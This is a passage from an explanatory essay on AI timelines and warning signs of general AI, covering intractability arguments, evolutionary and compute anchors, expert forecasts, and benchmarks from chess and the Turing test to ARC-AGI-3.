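Training a language model also follows a short rule. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage. If it gives the correct word probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near one. The computer then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

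new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error.

After training on trillions of words, the model can translate and write programs, though nobody wrote rules for either. Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that this kind of training can teach a model more than word associations. They trained a small model only on records of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's choice of moves changed to match.

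So the complexity of a finished mind is a poor measure of how hard it is to build. But even if the reply is correct, this particular rule may not produce general AI with the data and computing that companies can afford. A short rule may also be very slow, as evolution was.

### What sceptics say is missing now

Many of today's sceptics take that middle position. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict the effects of actions. The psychologist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* cites his 2018 complaint that deep learning is "data hungry". Andrej Karpathy,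 a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away because AI agents still lacked several basic abilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread.

**Learning on the job.** A new employee who is corrected one day should do better the next. A language model doesn't learn this way because its connections normally stay fixed after its release, and Karpathy counts this among the main gaps. In the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and co-authors, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, the same as GPT-4, although its total score was more than twice as high. Developers have partly worked around the problem by letting assistants save notes and read them later. Notes can record a customer's preferences, but they can't give anyone a surgeon's manual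 skill. The gap has narrowed but not closed, and Hassabis lists continual learning among the unsolved problems.

**Reliability.** LeCun has argued that small errors accumulate when a model produces its answer piece by piece. If each step fails 1% of the time and no error is corrected, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. But if the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the probability rises to about 90%. Modern systems do check their work, so the simple version of LeCun's argument no longer holds.

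Consistency has still lagged behind ability. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, first tested GPT-5 in August 2025. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Later systems handle much longer tasks, so Narayanan and Kapoor's concern still applies, but to harder work. A firm that uses software to pay its invoices cares more about how often the software pays the wrong account than about the longest task it can complete.

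**Physical skill.** Moravec's paradox holds up best for physical skill. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so one of the promises Mitchell used as a warning has come true, though late and in limited areas. Homes are less orderly than roads, and when 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't yet learned. The gap in physical skill matters more for HLMI, which includes manual work, than for general AI defined by cognitive work.

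**Models of the world.** Present methods can produce partial models of the world, but nobody has shown that those models are dependable enough for general AI. Li's Othello model had something like an internal board. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on taxi routes in New York gave nearly perfect directions without having learned a coherent map. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a system of the kind he favours on more than a million hours of video, followed by about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places, with success rates of 65% to 80%.

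None of these gaps looks like proof that general AI is impossible, and several have narrowed since the sceptics described them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sceptics should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems become able to finish software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or come to do more than half of AI research.

People can doubt present methods without expecting a long wait. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was longer than AI company leaders predicted, but it falls several years before 2042, the year by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. If he is right, the missing abilities could arrive while people are still building the institutions meant to watch for them.

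## Can the difficulty of general AI be proved or estimated?

A proof that general AI is out of reach would end most of the dispute about early warning. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) still maintain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general AI is mathematically impossible, although Rapaport found no proof of this in their book. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a proof of a narrower claim. They argue that no practical method can learn to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour. Other researchers have tried to estimate the difficulty instead, using the history of life, the size of the genome and the computing power of brains.

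### The intractability theorem

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. A method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for a problem of size *n* takes a million steps when *n* is 100. One that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a supercomputer doing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need some 40,000 years to finish. So an intractable problem may have a solution, and people may solve small cases of it, but large cases take too long to solve in practice.

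van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including those nobody has yet invented. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, a smaller set *B<sub>s</sub>* counts as human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, short enough to fit in the available memory, for which

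Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of pure guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, the program needs to succeed only 6% of the time. Dr Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, if the chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and assume that a suitable program exists.

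They prove that it is intractable by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists think none exists.

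Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best program after enough attempts. If it clearly beat a coin toss, they would know that a perfect program existed, and if it didn't, they could be almost sure that none did. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is supposed to be impossible, no such method can exist.

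Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They argue that modelling language, memory and perception separately would not solve the problem, because a fast way to join the parts would give engineers a fast method for building the whole, which they conclude is impossible.

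### What is wrong with the proof, and what survives

Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the source of the data partway through. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples from human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

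The proof works if the method must succeed on every such source. But then it is about a universal learner, and computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed rules can't be learned from examples in a reasonable time. Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary source. People playing chess make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences.

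To show that the proof rules out too much, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the contest that AlexNet won. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to label those photographs should be intractable, yet AlexNet learned to do so. The same reasoning also implies that no program could learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues presented their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because a real engineer has worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier by giving her better data but may have made it harder by allowing that data to come from any source, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

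Repairing the proof would be difficult. Mathematicians would first need a definition of human behaviour precise enough to prove theorems about. They could instead look for some part of it that no program can learn, such as the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret key. But nobody expects a learner to predict those without the key, so we would learn little about intelligence from its failure. And when people do long calculations, they usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes the method easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to cover learning methods designed to suit their data. AlexNet, for example, applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, which works well for photographs.

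The theorem still refutes one argument for general AI, that a good enough method with enough data can learn anything. If learning from human data succeeds, it will be because human behaviour has regularities that the method can exploit. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour has enough of these regularities, and only experiments can answer that question. Even a sound proof would apply mainly to machines that imitate people, and a general AI need not imitate people.

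### What evolution can show

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without miracles, engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that this argument assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for being an observer restrict what observers can see. If both hypotheses predict the observation equally well, the likelihood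 ratio is one, and our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of the people created learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms, and wonders whether the coin landed heads or tails.

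Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so her room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That made tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learned her room number, so the two factors cancel and she is left with even odds.

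SSA implies that our existence alone is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. SIA implies that it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made the one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. People who find that absurd will want evidence from biology about how easily intelligence evolves.

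### Octopuses and hard steps

Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other branches of life. So if complex learning also evolved in those branches, that is evidence that it was not too hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The crow family, whose last common ancestor with people lived about 300 million years ago, evolved similar abilities. A crow named Betty, with no training for the task, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the first nervous systems to the level of octopuses and crows was probably not exceptionally hard.

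However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so if neurons evolved only through extraordinary luck, comparing the animals would not reveal it. Some unnoticed feature of that ancestor may also have made intelligence possible later. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to medicine. No other species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche and driving competitors extinct.

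The timing of evolution gives more evidence. Intelligence took roughly four billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will probably stay habitable for only about another billion, so intelligence took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the typical time for intelligence to evolve is probably far longer than a planet's lifetime, and that on most planets with life it never does. The typical time could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to a planet's lifetime. If it were far shorter, we should expect to have appeared much earlier.

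Robin Hanson's model assumes that intelligence requires several hard steps in sequence, each of which normally takes longer than the planet stays habitable. He compares this to someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes each, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next. A person who finishes with 12 minutes to spare has therefore probably opened about five hard locks, and certainly not hundreds.

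In the simplest version of the model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Earth succeeded about four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets (0.8<sup>7</sup>) would have succeeded this early. With 20 steps, about 1% would have, and with 100, about two in ten billion. Under the model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

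Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against theories in which intelligence needed a long series of lucky accidents. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could still be arbitrarily improbable. The model also can't rule out certain dead ends. If the first nervous system to appear takes over the planet, and most kinds of nervous system can't lead to human-level intelligence, the timing on the few successful planets would look the same as it would without these dead ends.

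How much this matters to AI depends on which steps needed luck. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life or find a planet with a stable climate, but if the difficult step was the basic design of the neuron, they might face it too.

### Genomes and computing power

The genome limits how complicated the inherited design of a mind can be. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so carries at most 2 bits. That comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the whole body, including the brain. As Kurzweil argued, this is too little to specify every circuit, since the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. The genome is therefore more like the code that trains a language model than like the trained model. Such code is far shorter than 750 megabytes.

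This weakens the claim that a mind is too complicated for anyone to specify, but it doesn't show that the specification is easy to find. There are 2<sup>6,000,000,000</sup> possible strings of 750 megabytes, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and the 750 megabytes don't include the cell's machinery.

Engineers could try to find a design for general AI by simulating evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would require. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, and adding ten times as many neurons again for other animals gives about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at once. Simulating each neuron with a very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time,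 so it needs 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. (The crudest model they mention needs one operation per second, which would make the lower end 10<sup>34</sup>.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and another century of improvement at the then-current rate would have multiplied that by about 10<sup>15</sup>. Today, 100,000 of the best AI chips together perform about 10<sup>20</sup> low-precision operations per second, a hundred billion times too few for even the lower end. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, whereas natural selection also favored traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could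 not say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used such comparisons to forecast transformative AI. Her "biological anchors" were totals for a whole training run, so they can't be compared directly with the rates above. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations (10<sup>15</sup> per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years). The highest was all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Between them were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and one for training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes.

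Cotra weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper chips and better algorithms, and reached a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor, which was the lowest. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 500 times the lifetime anchor, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The newest models have probably used more, though their developers seldom publish totals. If computing power had been all that was missing, some system trained with far less computation than Grok 4 should already have matched an adult. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.

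The evolutionary anchor, the highest, is still 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's total and 17 orders of magnitude above the lowest anchor. Even though evolution succeeded, this anchor may be too low because of the selection effect. If Earth was the one planet in a million where evolution succeeded, anyone repeating the process should expect to need a million times as much computation.

### Current forecasts

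Forecasters' dates also differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

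Other groups expect it sooner. The AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put HLMI at 2042. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, focuses on when AI systems will take over AI research. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put this in 2027, and the group has revised its dates more than once since.

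Much of this spread comes from different definitions of general AI. AI systems could take over AI research years before a machine could wire a house, so a forecaster could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2045 without contradiction. The wording of the question also affects the answers, as the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour showed.

But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition can't explain why its panel gave a later date than the AI researchers did. The panel considered AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. HLMI also includes physical work, so it should take longer, yet the researchers put it eight years earlier. The researchers also answered in December 2024, and the panel had seen more than a year of further progress when it answered. Differences in who answered and how the questions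 were framed probably account for some of the gap, and the rest may be real disagreement about how hard the problem is.

Definitions also cannot explain why forecasts change when the question stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Sarma and colleagues, the estimated time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even for questions that require skill in robotics. The forecasters had evidently seen something that changed their minds, but nobody can yet say whether they revised their estimates too much or too little, because there is no agreed arrival of AGI to check them against.

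## What happened when earlier warning signs were reached?

Past warning signs are easier to check than forecasts. People have been naming specific signs of general AI since 1950, and machines have reached several of them, so there is a record of what happened next. The last four signs in the table are the canaries that Etzioni proposed in 2020.

| Sign | Who proposed it | Why it seemed to need general intelligence | When machines reached it | What followed |
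|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Claude Shannon and others, from 1950 | Good players seemed to rely on thought and judgement | 1997 | Stronger chess programs |
| Beating a top Go player | Scientists and journalists, by 1997 | Go has too many possible moves to search, so it seemed to need intuition | 2016 | Wider use of learning by self-play |
| Winograd schemas | Hector Levesque, 2011 | Readers use common sense to solve them | 2019 | Harder versions of the test |
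| Turing test | Alan Turing, 1950 | A conversation can turn to any subject | 2025, in five-minute chats | Dispute about what the test measures |
| Setting its own learning problems | Etzioni | Engineers did this work for every system | Partly | New tests of exploration |
| Driving as well as people | Etzioni | Roads are unpredictable | Partly | Driverless taxis in some cities |
| AI doctors | Etzioni | The job combines many different skills | Partly | Trials of medical chatbots |
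| Substantive dialogue | Etzioni | It takes knowledge of language and the world | Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022 | Everyday use of chatbots |

### Chess and Go

Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that most people thought skilful chess required thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

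Go then became the test. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching through them becomes impractical much sooner. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times reported that a win over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming as good as human intelligence, and the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one 19 years later, in March 2016, after learning from human games and from playing against itself.

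Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that most people are bad at chess and Go and are no less intelligent for it. They say that AlphaGo's training methods greatly influenced later research, but that winning these games did not substantially change AI as a whole.

### Winograd schemas

Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted to test something nearly everyone can do. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. If a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", "they" means the council. If it refuses because "they advocated violence", "they" means the demonstrators.

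Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that always picks the nearest noun will get one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a sentence about a racecar going fast would give away the answer.

At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include designers of the challenge and the student behind the 72.5% result, concluded that the challenge had failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that machines would need common sense to work out the pronouns because people do, but the models managed it with patterns learned from vast amounts of text.

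In February 2011, Hofstadter warned an organiser of the challenge that it would attract engineers with clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and that they would not solve the problem of understanding.

Still, the 2019 programs were large language models trained on general text, the same approach that led to ChatGPT three years later. The result was weak evidence about common sense at the time, but anyone who asked which method had produced it would have learned which approach to watch.

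### The Turing test

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of the Turing test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online volunteers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen in 56% of its games, about as often as its human rivals. To check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which was chosen in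 23% of its games, and an older model, GPT-4o, which was chosen in 21%.

The two successful models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Jones and Bergen reply that a persona can't explain everything, because to win a game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. But they say the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the better clues that a witness was human was not knowing something any AI should know, so a model did better by hiding what it knew.

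*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final answers were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With only 36 games, the result doesn't rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

A model can pass the test and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the visual puzzles in a set called ARC-AGI-1, which take people about 30 seconds each.

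### Etzioni's signs in late 2026

Dialogue is the clearest success among Etzioni's warning signs, although his evidence was already out of date when he published it. He asked Alexa a question modelled on a Winograd schema, and it failed. Three months earlier, researchers at the institute he ran had achieved the 90.1% score on such schemas. He had tested a household product, while the best systems in 2020 were still in laboratories.

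Driving is harder to judge. In an article reprinted in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, Etzioni says that self-driving cars count as a warning sign only if they drive at human level, not if they merely reduce accidents. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But in December 2025 Waymo had to recall its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, the kind of situation Etzioni had in mind.

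AI doctors have passed parts of the test. In a trial published in 2025, Google's AMIE system and primary-care doctors held separate text consultations with actors playing patients, and specialists rated AMIE higher on most measures. The trial did not cover physical examinations or responsibility for a patient over months.

The LessWrong critic doubted that AI would formulate its own learning problems within ten years. Six years later, GPT-6 Astra can enter an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions, work out what it needs to discover, and write programs to check its predictions. But people designed these games, and working out what to discover in them is much less than deciding that driving is worth learning, as Etzioni's learner driver does.

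### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid the problem that chess and Go had exposed. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or by building their own knowledge into the program. He thought intelligence should instead be measured by how efficiently a system learns something new.

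Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling any closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and each has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

Early progress on the puzzles was slow. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (December 2024) reported that a later contest raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, and called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used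 far more computing power. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in 2026.

The foundation considers o3's result a correct early signal. Language models had barely improved on the puzzles as they grew, but o3, which worked through problems step by step before answering, scored much higher. Models of that type were soon doing much of the routine work in programming. The foundation is judging its own benchmark, but the jump in scores did come before the programming products.

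*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presented a harder version, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average and require several rules at once. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records the scores at the end of 2025:

- 24% for the best contest entry.
- 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle.
- 54% for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to revise its solutions repeatedly, at $30 a puzzle.

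Some of that progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent thousands of them, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign that models had at least seen the format. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), though its instructions did not mention the code.

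### Version 3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of controls, and is not told the rules or the aim. Later levels combine what earlier levels taught. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI system needs *a*, its score for that level is

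(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a cap a little above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, scores one-fifteenth, or 6.7%. At release the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was failing almost everything beyond the easiest levels.

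"Humans can solve 100%" means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline comes only from people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average person's performance.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit in its memory.

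OpenAI had already turned on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage by pointing out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from OpenAI's. On the Standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Memory explains much of the rest. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness, well above its best result on the Standard one.

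However, the 99.9% came from OpenAI memory features that were not specific to any game and worked across the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. By contrast, researchers had earlier built a harness around particular public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the higher score is closer to what a customer using the memory features could get.

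ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a "step-function change" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at launch that a top score would not prove general AI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside the games. Chollet's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and the 55 games behind Astra's score test only a small share of those skills.

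### How forecasters did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted progress on several benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

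| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. Those who did better on short-term questions had no consistent view of long-term risks, so the tournament doesn't show whose opinion of general AI to trust.

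A newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That was only five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one forecaster's January 2026 prediction for the length of software task AI could complete already looked too low by early March.

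Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores do not necessarily underestimate how near general AI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores in mathematics. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think general AI is decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure progress towards it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is several decades away.

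### Poor signs or moving targets?

One explanation for this record is that the signs never showed whether general AI was near or far off. Chess is the strongest evidence for this explanation. If "near" means within ten years, Deep Blue's win was a false alarm for anyone who treated it as a warning. The ten years after the Go result ended in March 2026, so whether it was a false alarm depends on whether Huang is right that AGI arrived this year. The Winograd, dialogue and Turing results are too recent to judge.

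According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every ARC-AGI version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers keep only the tasks that current systems fail, the first scores will be near zero however close general AI is, and a steep rise afterwards will partly reflect that low starting point.

The other explanation is that people redefine the target whenever a machine reaches it. Shannon predicted this for chess, and the ARC Prize Foundation calls the gap between AI and people a moving target. One way to check is to see whether an objection came before or after the machine succeeded. Some critics objected beforehand, so they were not redefining the target in response to a success. Hofstadter criticised Winograd schemas eight years before machines solved them, philosophers doubted the Turing test in the 1960s, and ARC Prize issued its warning about version 3 before any model did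 well on it.

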